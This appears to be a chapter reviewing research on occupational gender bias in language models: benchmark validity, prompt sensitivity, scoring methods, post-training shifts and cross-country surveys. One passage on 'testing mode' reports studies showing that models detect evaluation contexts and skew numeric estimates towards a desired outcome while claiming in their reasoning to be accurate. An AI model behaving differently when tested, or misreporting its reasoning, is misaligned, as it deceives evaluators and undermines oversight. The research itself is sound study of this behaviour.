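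In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) worked around the shortage of models by retraining three speech-input models to give stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers to multiple-choice questions, then testing them on other tasks. After anti-stereotyped training on one benchmark, Qwen2-Audio gave anti-stereotyped answers to at least 99% of new questions from that benchmark. On a second benchmark, based on Kotek, Dockum and Sun's ambiguous sentences, its share of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 27% to 53% for male voices but only from 23% to 25% for female ones. In longer tasks, including career advice and a bedtime story, the effects were modest and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what the training aimed for.

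This result is a useful warning about using short tests as training targets, since a developer could fix the score without changing the stories. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose answers might still reflect their associations. Training on lettered answers may only teach a model a habit for multiple-choice questions and leave its associations unchanged. The longer tasks also used only ten synthetic voices per gender.

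The best evidence on whether bias tests agree comes from Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), who ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. None of the benchmarks used occupational stories, so this does not replicate the earlier study, but the sample is more than seven times as large. Model rankings on different bias benchmarks often correlated weakly. Rankings on gender and race questions from the same benchmark agreed far more than rankings on gender questions from two different benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.72. The design of a test therefore affected the rankings more than the group it was about. The pattern held for models released since October 2024.

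BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This is a failure of divergent validity, so a rising BBQ score may only mean that the model reasons better.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the bias tests are badly made. They point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs. Those signs need not correlate with one another, and this does not make the score a worse measure. Gender bias in stories and in personas could likewise be separate components, in which case a low correlation between them would be a reason to measure both.

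## How prompt wording changes the measured bias

A model's bias could reasonably differ between stories, personas and language exercises, because these are different tasks. A more basic reliability check keeps the task the same and changes only the wording of the prompt. If the score then changes a lot, a comparison with workforce shares depends partly on how the researcher happened to word the prompt. Gao and Kreiss (2025) ran this check in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* because they suspected that models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test for gender bias.

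### Four versions of one question

Gao and Kreiss varied two features of their prompts. Some prompts mentioned gender and others did not. Some contained an explicit instruction or question, while others just broke off for the model to continue. One of their tasks had all four combinations:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear bald is" | "What word immediately comes to mind when you hear bald? The word is:" |
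| Gender mentioned | "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear bald is" | "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear bald? The pronoun is:" |

They call this the association task. In the completion task, the model continues a description such as "There is a person with long hair." In the multiple-choice task, it picks the next word from a list, and in the sentence-completion task, it picks one of several sentences. Only 11 of the 16 possible combinations exist, mainly because a model can't pick from a list without an instruction.

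The six open models date from 2023 and 2024: Phi-3-small, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The items were all physical attributes, not occupations, and included being strong, slim or bald, and having a moustache.

For each prompt, Gao and Kreiss read off the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", including forms such as "him" and "hers", as shares of the total for all three. To compare two prompts, they added up the absolute differences between the shares and halved the sum. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. An invented example:

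| Prompt | "he" | "she" | "they" | Distance from the first row | Male share if "they" is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | 60% | 20% | 20% | | 75% |
| Gender mentioned, model X | 35% | 25% | 40% | 0.25 | 58% |
| Gender mentioned, model Y | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0.20 | 75% |

For model X, the distance is (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.25, so a quarter of the probability has moved between pronouns.

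### A shift from "he" to "they"

Most of the models had an average distance of about 0.5. On average, mentioning gender had a larger effect (around 0.6 for most models) than adding an instruction, but in some models the effect of the instruction ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the attribute. Gao and Kreiss interpret 0.5 as a change of pronoun in about half the cases. That isn't quite right, because the distance can be 0.5 even when the most likely pronoun stays the same. For example, a model that goes from 100% "he" to 50% "he", 25% "she" and 25% "they" has moved by 0.5.

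When the prompt looked more like a bias test, the models generally became less likely to answer "he" and more likely to answer "they", while the change for "she" varied. Only 1.5% of the answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so the models were not simply stating a gender later in the answer.

Mentioning gender affected Llama 3.1 8B much less than the other models. Gao and Kreiss call it Meta-Llama-3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the base model, but they write that all six models were instruction-tuned. If it was the base model, its result would fit their suggestion that models pick up this sensitivity in post-training, though one model is weak evidence.

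Some of the measured shift probably comes from the prompts themselves. As printed, the multiple-choice list offers "She" but not "They" when the prompt does not mention gender, and "They" but not "She" when it does. This difference alone would push answers towards "they". The association task asks which word comes to mind, which gives a model little reason to answer with a pronoun. Without an instruction or a mention of gender, between 61% and 91% of the answers contained no pronoun, so the three shares there describe a small part of what the models would write.

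This may also not be a test of reliability. A reliable metric gives similar results when irrelevant details change, but "which word" and "which gendered pronoun" are different questions, so different results for them do not make a metric unreliable. The instruction is a better example of an irrelevant detail, and it had the smaller effect. Gao and Kreiss also did not test prompts reworded without either cue, so their averages do not show how much of the shift any rewording would have produced.

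### What carries over to occupations

The shift would probably differ in size for occupations, because a moustache is strong evidence that someone is a man and most occupations are weaker evidence of gender. There is also no official statistic on slimness to compare the answers with.

The movement towards "they" matters more, because most occupational metrics ignore that pronoun. In the last column of the invented example, "they" takes probability mostly from "he" in model X, and the measured male share falls from 75% to 58%. In model Y, it takes from "he" and "she" in proportion, so the male share stays at 75% although a fifth of the probability has moved. A score built on male and female words can therefore miss a large change in how a model writes, or report part of it as a change in bias.

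*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) leaves singular "they" out of its test of 80 occupations because models produce it so often that it would skew the results. A model that wrote "they" for nearly every worker would therefore be scored only on its few remaining answers.

There is direct evidence that prompt wording affects occupational scores. GPT-3's average occupation score nearly doubled when the word "competent" came before the job. Delobelle and colleagues found that different, supposedly neutral templates gave BERT-type models scores that were unrelated to one another. *Testing Occupational Gender Bias in Language Models* (2022), whose later version covers ten open models, found that certain added prompts reduce the measured association between jobs and gender. These results don't show that occupational scores change because a prompt looks like a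 test, and nobody seems to have examined that separately.

### Reading probabilities or counting answers

Gao and Kreiss also compared two ways of scoring the same prompts, one using the probabilities and the other counting the pronouns in ten generated answers. The scores based on counts shifted more when the wording changed. Gao and Kreiss describe this as an amplification of bias, but they are comparing how far scores shift between prompts, not how biased the models look under one prompt.

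Counting only a model's top answer can cause both kinds of amplification. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.45. If only the top answer counts, the result is "he" 100% of the time. If a small change in wording swaps the two probabilities, each moves by only 0.10, but the top answer is now always "she", so the distance between the two sets of answers is 1.

The size of the effect depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how closely sampling follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a 55% preference for "he" produces "he" in 55% of answers on average. A lower temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so the share becomes 60% at T = 0.5, 73% at 0.2 and 88% at 0.1. Gao and Kreiss used each model's default settings, so the temperature may have differed between models. Ten answers per prompt is also a small sample. If a model splits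 evenly between "he" and "she", the share of "he" in two batches of ten answers to the same prompt will differ by 18 percentage points on average.

Scoring a model on its top answers rather than its probabilities can greatly change how it compares with labour statistics. Suppose a model's probabilities exactly match the workforce shares of the five invented jobs from the first section, which are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10%. If a researcher records only the model's top answers and splits the tie, the shares become 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0%. These are the same as the shares for model B, which assigns every job entirely to its majority gender. The stereotype score rises from 0.60 to 1.00 and the neutrality score from 0.48 to 0.80. A study would then report that the model exaggerates the workforce's gender imbalances, which is true of an application that acts on the top answers but not of the model's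 probabilities.

The permitted answers can matter as much as the scoring. One model that Havinga tested answered "girl" in 85% of cases when it had to guess who wrote a phrase that gave no clue to gender. When "can't tell" was an option, it gave that answer for every such phrase. Another model answered "non-binary" 60% of the time when asked to imagine the writer and 33% when asked who most likely wrote the phrase.

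### Two earlier tests with a few words added

Gao and Kreiss tested whether published results would hold after a small edit to the prompts. They reran parts of two earlier studies, adding words that drew attention to gender.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and Mitigation of Gender Bias in LLMs*, had models continue text that mentions neither gender nor a stereotype. Gao and Kreiss added "while inferring the described person's gender" to the instruction, and all three bias scores fell in all four models they ran (two versions each of Llama 2 and Vicuna). The score for openly gendered words fell by 0.22 to 0.65. Gao and Kreiss report only the reductions, not the original levels, and they give the overall sensitivity of Vicuna 13B as 0.396 in one place and 0.596 in another. Oddly, models told to infer a gender used fewer gendered words, which suggests that the mention of gender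 made them more cautious, although the added clause also changes the task.

Gao and Kreiss made a cleaner edit to the other study, adding only the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the front of each prompt. In that study, *Measuring bias in Instruction-Following models with P-AT*, Onorati, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023) turned WEAT into a set of questions, such as whether a male or a female student would enjoy an algebra lesson more. For two equally long lists of topics, the score is the share of maths topics assigned to men minus the share of arts topics assigned to men. Gao and Kreiss also report the entropy of the answers, which is 1 when a model gives both answers equally often and 0 when it always gives the same one. The table shows each value before and after the addition for the four sizes of Google's Flan-T5.

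| Model | Score, maths and arts | Entropy | Score, science and arts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.25 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.65 → 0.13 |
| Large | 0.42 → −0.10 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.35 → −0.14 | 0.73 → 0.39 |
| XL | 0.85 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.12 | 0.83 → 0.43 |
| XXL | 0.80 → 0.19 | 0.96 → 0.35 | 0.78 → 0.17 | 0.95 → 0.46 |

Adding three words to the prompt shrank six of the eight scores by at least 70% and reversed the two for the Large model. A published score of 0.80 on this test therefore means little without the exact prompt.

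Entropy fell in every case, which makes it doubtful that the models became fairer. Lower entropy means that they gave the same answer for more of the topics. A model that answers "woman" to everything gets a score of zero and looks unbiased, because it gives the same answer for maths and art. The XL model's entropy of 0.53 is about what a mix of 88% one answer and 12% the other would give. Constant answers also made RoBERTa look well matched to the American workforce.

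Neither rerun tested occupations. Dong and colleagues' templates include jobs, but Gao and Kreiss used a different part of the data, written by a language model.

### Rewordings that mean the same

Later studies changed the wording without adding hints. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave BBQ questions to 26 open models in ten formats, varying details such as the instruction and whether the answer letters were capitalized. Some of the gender questions are about jobs. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was or that there is not enough information.

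On questions whose text does not give the answer, a model's highest and lowest bias scores across prompt formats differed by 2 to 22 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ranking of the models also changed. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two formats ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, and at 0.43 more than a quarter of the pairs of models swap places. Showing the models a few worked examples first reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

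*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of this kind of instability to the scoring method. When a second language model judged the answers, results varied much less between prompts and the rankings agreed more closely. Hida and colleagues scored the most probable answer letter, so this objection may apply to some of their findings. The scoring method can't explain a change in what a model writes, however. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (2025) found that rewriting test items in an informal style lowered bias scores by up to 8.33% in a Llama 2 model.

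*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 stereotyped statements about gender and several other subjects. When asked in five equivalent ways whether they agreed with a statement, the models changed their answer at least once for 17.1% of model-statement pairs. But models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. In a matched comparison, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical prompts. Rewording therefore added only about 4 percentage points to the models' ordinary inconsistency, and the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

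Changing the task format had a larger effect than paraphrasing. When Gan and colleagues put the same statements into four formats modelled on different benchmarks, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking in at least one format. Recent models therefore seem fairly robust to paraphrase but much less robust to the choice of test.

### Whether models recognise a test

Gao and Kreiss call the shift they found "testing mode." The phrase suggests that the model knows it is being tested, but they are careful not to claim this. Text about gender bias presumably uses "they" more often than other text, and a model that has learned this pattern will write "they" when a prompt resembles such text. Mentioning gender also had a larger effect than adding an instruction, which suggests that the shift comes from the topic rather than the exam format.

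More recent work makes the stronger explanation harder to dismiss. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models all distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use, at least in some of their layers. A model could use that distinction to answer a bias test more carefully than an ordinary request, but the distinction alone does not show that any model does. Reading a model's reasoning might not reveal whether it does. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had models estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, when an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models' estimates shifted towards that side to some degree, and many of the models claimed in their reasoning to be giving accurate and honest figures. None of the tasks concerned gender.

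A simple control would help separate the two explanations. A researcher could compare "Gender Bias Test:", which labels the prompt as a test and names its topic, with "Vocabulary test:", which only labels it as a test, and with a passing mention of gender, which does neither.

### Spreading the same budget over more prompts

Researchers can use many prompts without collecting more responses. Gan and colleagues compared audits with 200 responses per model. When all 200 came from a single template, the bias score was off by 10.6 points on average, and 20.6% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order. When the responses were spread at random over 360 templates, the error fell to 1.9 points and the share of misranked pairs to 4.8%. Error was measured against the average over all 360 templates, so the spread sample was bound to come closer, but the improvement is still large.

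Published bias scores should include the variation between prompts. If a score has a standard deviation of 8 points across wordings, the 95% margin of error is about ±16 points for a score from a single wording and about ±3.5 for an average over 20 wordings. Comparisons between two models should use the same wordings for both, because any effect the wordings have on both models then cancels out of the difference between their scores.

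Averaging cannot remove an effect that all the prompts share. For example, twenty prompts that each ask for a gendered pronoun will all look like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss suggest adding filler items, a method from psychology that uses unrelated questions to hide the purpose of a study. It also matters whether the prompts resemble the intended use. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, describe one study in which models consistently matched men's names with male-dominated jobs, and another in which models gave men's and women's résumés equal scores. They argue that such conflicting results help show where a bias appears, and that a researcher interested in hiring should prefer the test closer to hiring.

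Studies should report both probabilities and sampled answers where the developer makes probabilities available. Probabilities show slight preferences that would be exaggerated by looking only at the model's top answers. Answers sampled at the settings an application will use show what its users would get. A comparison with workforce shares should also report how much the skew and the mean error vary between wordings, because a shift common to all jobs does not change the correlation.

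## Story-writing models that show more women than the workforce

Across several quite different prompts, most recent chat models overrepresent women relative to employment figures when they invent a worker whose gender the prompt doesn't specify. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed the opposite tendency.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* asked ten models for "a story opening and setting" about a named main character with one of 106 occupations. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Google's Gemini, three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, each in a new conversation so that it could not balance a male carpenter in one story with a female one in the next. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and was correct for 98.77% of 3,000 hand-labelled stories.

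Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of the main characters. In every model, the median occupation had less than 20% men, compared with 47.3% in the American workforce. The models often made most lawyers women, though people rate the occupation as neutral or slightly male. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only 5.

Those last two counts must use a strict rule, because if a model's median occupation has less than 20% men, at least 53 of the 106 occupations are more than 80% female in that model. The 35 are presumably the occupations that exceeded 80% in all ten models, or in their pooled stories.

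### The order of the jobs

The models still ranked the jobs much as people do. The table shows how far each model's average share of women exceeded the workforce share. It also uses Kendall's tau to show how well each model's ranking of jobs agreed with the workforce and with people's ratings.

| Model | Women above workforce share (points) | Tau with workforce | Tau with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
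| Gemma 2 2B | 14.0 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

How much a model overrepresents women barely predicts how closely it follows the workforce's ranking of occupations. Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro exceed the workforce share by nearly the same amount, but one follows the workforce ranking far more closely than the other. Across the ten models, the correlation between the first two columns of numbers is 0.06.

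Every model agreed more closely with the ratings than with the workforce, and the researchers conclude that the models mirror people's perceptions more than the labour market. The difference averages 0.08, or about 225 of the 5,565 pairs of jobs. Part of it could come from how job titles were matched to the official figures. People rated the exact words used in the prompts, but the official figures sometimes cover a broader category. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one official row. A poor match lowers agreement with the workforce but does not affect agreement with the ratings. The results from the ten models are also not independent confirmations, because all the models were tested on the same jobs and compared with the same ratings.

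### One model at four stages of training

The usual explanation for the lean toward women is post-training. Developers may have overcorrected the male lean of older models, or they may have caused the change unintentionally. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* supports this explanation with a comparison to GPT-2 XL, which predates such training and wrote about a male protagonist in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also dates from 2019 and was trained on different text, so post-training is only one possible cause.

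Gadhia and colleagues ran a better test by following a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through its training. They compared the base model with the versions after imitation training, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 20 stories for every combination of 15 occupations, two education levels (with and without a university education) and four temperatures, for a total of 9,600 stories across all versions. The prompts stated no gender.

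A second language model labelled the characters' gender. It recovered the gender in 90.5% of the stories where the prompt stated one. Of those stories, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronoun, but the labelling model returned "none" for only 4.0%. A name or other cue will have indicated the gender in many of these first-person stories. Where there was no cue, the labelling model may have assigned a gender based on the job, adding its own stereotypes to those of OLMo 3.

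Gadhia and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so if three characters in four are women, the odds of a woman are 3. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after imitation training, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. This is what those ratios would do to three invented jobs:

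| Women in the base model | After imitation (2.31) | After preferences (2.77) | After reinforcement (3.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

An odds ratio of 3.14 raises women's share by 26 percentage points in an evenly split job but by only 7 in a job that is already 90% female, so it does not mean three times as many women.

The 95% intervals (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62) all lie above 1, so the later versions write about women more often than the base model does. A steady increase from stage to stage is less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily and the study compares each stage only with the base model.

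Most of the increase came with imitation training, but the prompt also changed at that step and may account for some of the 2.31. The prompt then stayed the same through the end of reinforcement learning, while the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14 / 2.31).

Details unrelated to training had effects of similar size. A university education doubled the odds that the character was a woman, and raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut those odds by about 60%. The prompts also invited the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity", and Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender can make models less likely to write "he". This cannot fully explain the lean toward women, which also appeared in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, where the prompt did not mention gender.

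OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to the 2025 American figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap widened with each training stage. Occupation still affected the odds that a worker was a woman far more than training did. With artists as the baseline, the odds ratios were 8.21 for secretaries, 7.40 for nurses and 2.29 for teachers, but 0.23 for engineers, 0.14 for programmers, 0.016 for mechanics and 0.006 for carpenters. The odds for secretaries were more than a thousand times those for carpenters, while all of post-training changed the odds by a factor of about three.

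These occupational ratios combine data from all four versions of the model. The regression behind them assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every job, so it could not have detected a change in the order of the jobs. Gadhia and colleagues' conclusion that the base model's stereotypes persist is based instead on the shares for each occupation, where male-dominated jobs are still the least likely to go to a woman.

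The choice of occupations is another weakness. Gadhia and colleagues started with 284 titles, kept the 84 that were suitable and common enough in the fine-tuning data, and picked 15 partly based on preliminary tests of the base model. They looked for mostly male jobs that the model gave to women, and for jobs where the model and the workforce skewed toward the same gender, but not for mostly female jobs that the model gave to men. This selection could exaggerate the model's skew toward women, although the base model's share of women exceeded the workforce's for nearly all 84 titles.

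Some of the official categories also fit badly. Gadhia and colleagues compared gardeners with landscaping and groundskeeping workers, a mostly male trade, but a gardener in a story may well be someone who looks after roses. They had to compare entrepreneurs with "Managers, all other". The results come from one small model writing in English, though they cite a master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon that found a similar female lean in other models relative to Swiss labour statistics.

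### What the training data can explain

OLMo 3's developers publish its fine-tuning data, so Gadhia and colleagues could look there for the cause. They counted 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones. This 7.7% surplus is very small compared with an odds ratio of 2.31. Most of the 284 occupational titles leaned male in the data, so a model that copied those associations would have shifted towards men.

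However, these counts do not rule out the fine-tuning data as a cause. The researchers labelled the gender of each occupation in the user's messages, but fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the responses. The totals also cover the whole collection, not just its fiction, and a few thousand stories with heroines could teach a model to write about women while barely changing those totals. Retraining the model without those stories, or with their genders swapped, would show whether they are responsible.

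In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had already traced an older model, OLMo 7B, back to its training text, which came from Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

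They then generated more than three million texts with the base model and two post-trained versions. The SFT version had only imitation training, and the Instruct version also had preference training. The table shows how far each version's share of women was above or below the share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Type of job | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
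| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

The base model under-represented women even compared with a corpus that already leaned male, and post-training more than reversed its male lean. The shift varied by occupation, which a single odds ratio for all jobs would hide. Judging by the distances from an even split that Thaler and colleagues report, women's share rose from about 13% to 68% in computing and mathematics, multiplying the odds by 14, and from about 7% to 27% in construction, multiplying the odds by 5.

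The post-training data again contained more male words than female ones. In the examples for imitation training, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. In the preference data, the accepted answers leaned male by 12.8 points and the rejected ones by 20.4. Preference training moves a model towards the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones, so it could push the model towards women even though both sets of answers lean male. Thaler and colleagues suggest this mechanism but did not test it by retraining the model. Because of this possibility, a data set's totals alone are not enough to rule it out as the cause.

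### Two base models that start on opposite sides

Both studies found that post-training makes OLMo models portray more workers as women. Their base-model results differ, with the older model showing too few women relative to the workforce and the newer one too many. If the newer result is right, OLMo 3 already overrepresented women before post-training increased their share further.

Differences in the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model short fragments to continue, such as "The [occupation] is". Gadhia and colleagues gave theirs a paragraph introducing a personal narrative about someone's background, aspirations and challenges. Personal narratives on the web may be about women more often than passing remarks about engineers are. GPT-3 also leaned male when researchers gave it a short fragment.

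The two studies also measured gender differently. Thaler and colleagues searched each text for gendered words and excluded texts that had none or had both male and female words, so a story about a female doctor and her husband would not count. Gadhia and colleagues used a model to classify gender from the whole story and excluded only stories labeled "none".

The training text had also changed between the two models. The developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a late phase of the base model's training on 100 billion tokens of selected material. About 6% of this was instruction data and another 8% was worked-out reasoning, some of it written by other language models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The "base" version of OLMo 3 had therefore already been trained on some of the kind of material that turns a model into an assistant, and it could have picked up a female lean from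 the models that wrote it. However, most of the phase consisted of mathematics, code and web pages, which makes it a less obvious source of ideas about nurses and carpenters.

Nobody appears to have separated these explanations, although it would be easy to do. Both base models are public, so a researcher could give each model both sets of prompts and label all the texts the same way. If OLMo 3 leaned male on the short fragments, the prompt would be the main cause.

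### Lean, order and one-sidedness

A model that moves from mostly men to mostly women has changed its skew, but it may be just as stereotyped as before. In the table of odds ratios, tripling the odds raises the average share of women from 48% to 62% and leaves the jobs in the same order. A correlation with workforce shares would not detect this shift, as happened with model A in the five-job example. A skew score would detect it but would not measure whether the stereotype remained. A developer could therefore honestly report either a large change or no change in the same model, depending on which metric they used.

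The neutrality score does not solve the problem, because it does not show which gender holds more of a job. Thaler and colleagues' version runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for a job held entirely by one gender. The base model scored 0.35, the SFT version 0.21 and the Instruct version 0.25. The last two scores are similar, but the Instruct version gave women a much larger share of the jobs.

A model can also give nearly all workers in a job the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In the typical occupation, the share of profiles with the same gender was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. For most jobs, then, the comparison with the workforce shows which gender the model usually assigned but very little about proportions.

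The models usually gave most characters in an occupation the gender that holds the majority in the real workforce. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority was reversed, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians remained heavily male. The OLMo results show the same pattern, with professional jobs shifting towards women much more readily than manual ones.

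Whether the models showed more or fewer women than the workforce overall depended on the calculation. Averaged over jobs, the profiles contained somewhat more women than the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues also fitted a curve and read off its value at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women. At that point, the share of women was 10.7 points above the workforce share for GPT-4, 9.1 for DeepSeek and 6.9 for Mistral, but 7.6 points below it for Gemini. A single curve for all four models put the share 6.1 points below. Yet Gemini had more reversed majorities than any other model, including those for the developers and engineers. The fitting method gives less weight to unusual occupations, which may be why these large reversals hardly affected the result.

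How researchers collect the stories can matter just as much. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covered 25 occupations and found a gender difference of only about 2%, though every model still wrote more stories about women. With the study's mitigation method, a Claude model wrote 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 jobs. If each story were independent and equally likely to be about a woman or a man, only about 16% of jobs, or four of the 25, would split 12 to 12. Something must have balanced the stories against one another, which would not happen when separate users each ask for one story about a nurse.

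### How the models describe the women

Stories that include more women do not necessarily portray them better. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites earlier work which found that GPT-3's stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power.

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations without stating a gender. In most occupations, women made up a larger share of the generated people than of the workforce. This overrepresentation was stronger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in the older GPT-3.5.

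The researchers then sorted the texts by gender, using pronouns and titles such as "Mrs.", and found the words that were significantly more common for women or for men in the same job. In GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of engineers, for example, "empowered" and "young" were associated with women, and "startup" and "technical" with men. The researchers made similar lists from texts whose prompts did state a gender.

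To compare the lists, the researchers represented each word as a vector and measured its distance to the nearest word on another list. For example, if the words for women whose gender the model chose are on average 0.3 away from the list for stated women and 0.6 away from the list for stated men, the score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. A negative score means that the words are closer to those for stated women. In every model and occupation tested, the words for characters whose gender the model chose were closer to the list for the same stated gender. This means that even when the model chooses the gender itself, the rest of the biography varies with that gender.

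The resemblance grew from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, so the share of women and the difference in portrayal both increased. Words such as "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire", "diversity" and "advocate" marked women across many jobs, and "sports" and "basketball" marked men. Mickel and colleagues argue that even flattering words can do harm. For instance, repeatedly describing women as advocates for diversity suggests that women are responsible for fixing unequal workplaces.

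That reading is debatable, and statistical significance does not show that a reader would notice the difference. The researchers grouped the marked words into 1,500 clusters, and only 30 of these leaned clearly towards one gender and recurred in at least three occupations for every model. The method also needs enough texts about both genders, so the researchers excluded the most one-sided jobs, those in which women or men were less than 10% of the characters.

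When their prompts stated the gender, Gadhia and colleagues found a different kind of inequality, in how much the stories about one type of worker varied in content. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made stories about men much more varied but had little effect on stories about women, which ended up about half a standard deviation less varied. This gap largely disappeared when OLMo 3 chose the gender itself. The two studies are compatible, because stories about women can be as varied as stories about men and still use different words.

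Labour statistics record how many nurses are women, but not how many of those women are empathetic or do yoga. Researchers can therefore assess these traits only by comparing the women and men that a model generates for the same job.

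## Labour statistics, local surveys and media in four countries

The evidence that chat models write about too many women comes almost entirely from English prompts, and most of it relies on American employment figures. Kazemi and colleagues tested eight models in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. In Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, the models' scripts leaned clearly towards men. The researchers also asked people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who does which job, and checked the answers and labour statistics against each other where they could.

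### Thirty Americans and 205 Indians

The survey had 695 respondents: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. It covered 12 occupations, from engineer to subsistence farmer, and 10 domestic activities, such as shopping for groceries. Respondents rated who most often does each of these in their country, on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

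Answers differed by country for some familiar jobs. Americans described secretaries as mostly women, while Indians described them as more often men. Hairdressers were strongly female in the American answers and close to neutral in the Indian ones. A model that reproduced American workforce shares would therefore represent India poorly.

The table shows how the average answers correlated with official figures for the 12 occupations. Kazemi and colleagues found no comparable data for Kenya or Nigeria.

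| Country | All occupations | Formal jobs | Informal jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| India | 0.42 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

An average of 30 respondents' answers is precise enough to put a dozen jobs in order. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.18 on a scale four points long. The small number of jobs limits precision more, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. However, the answers of 30 volunteers can't show what Americans in general believe.

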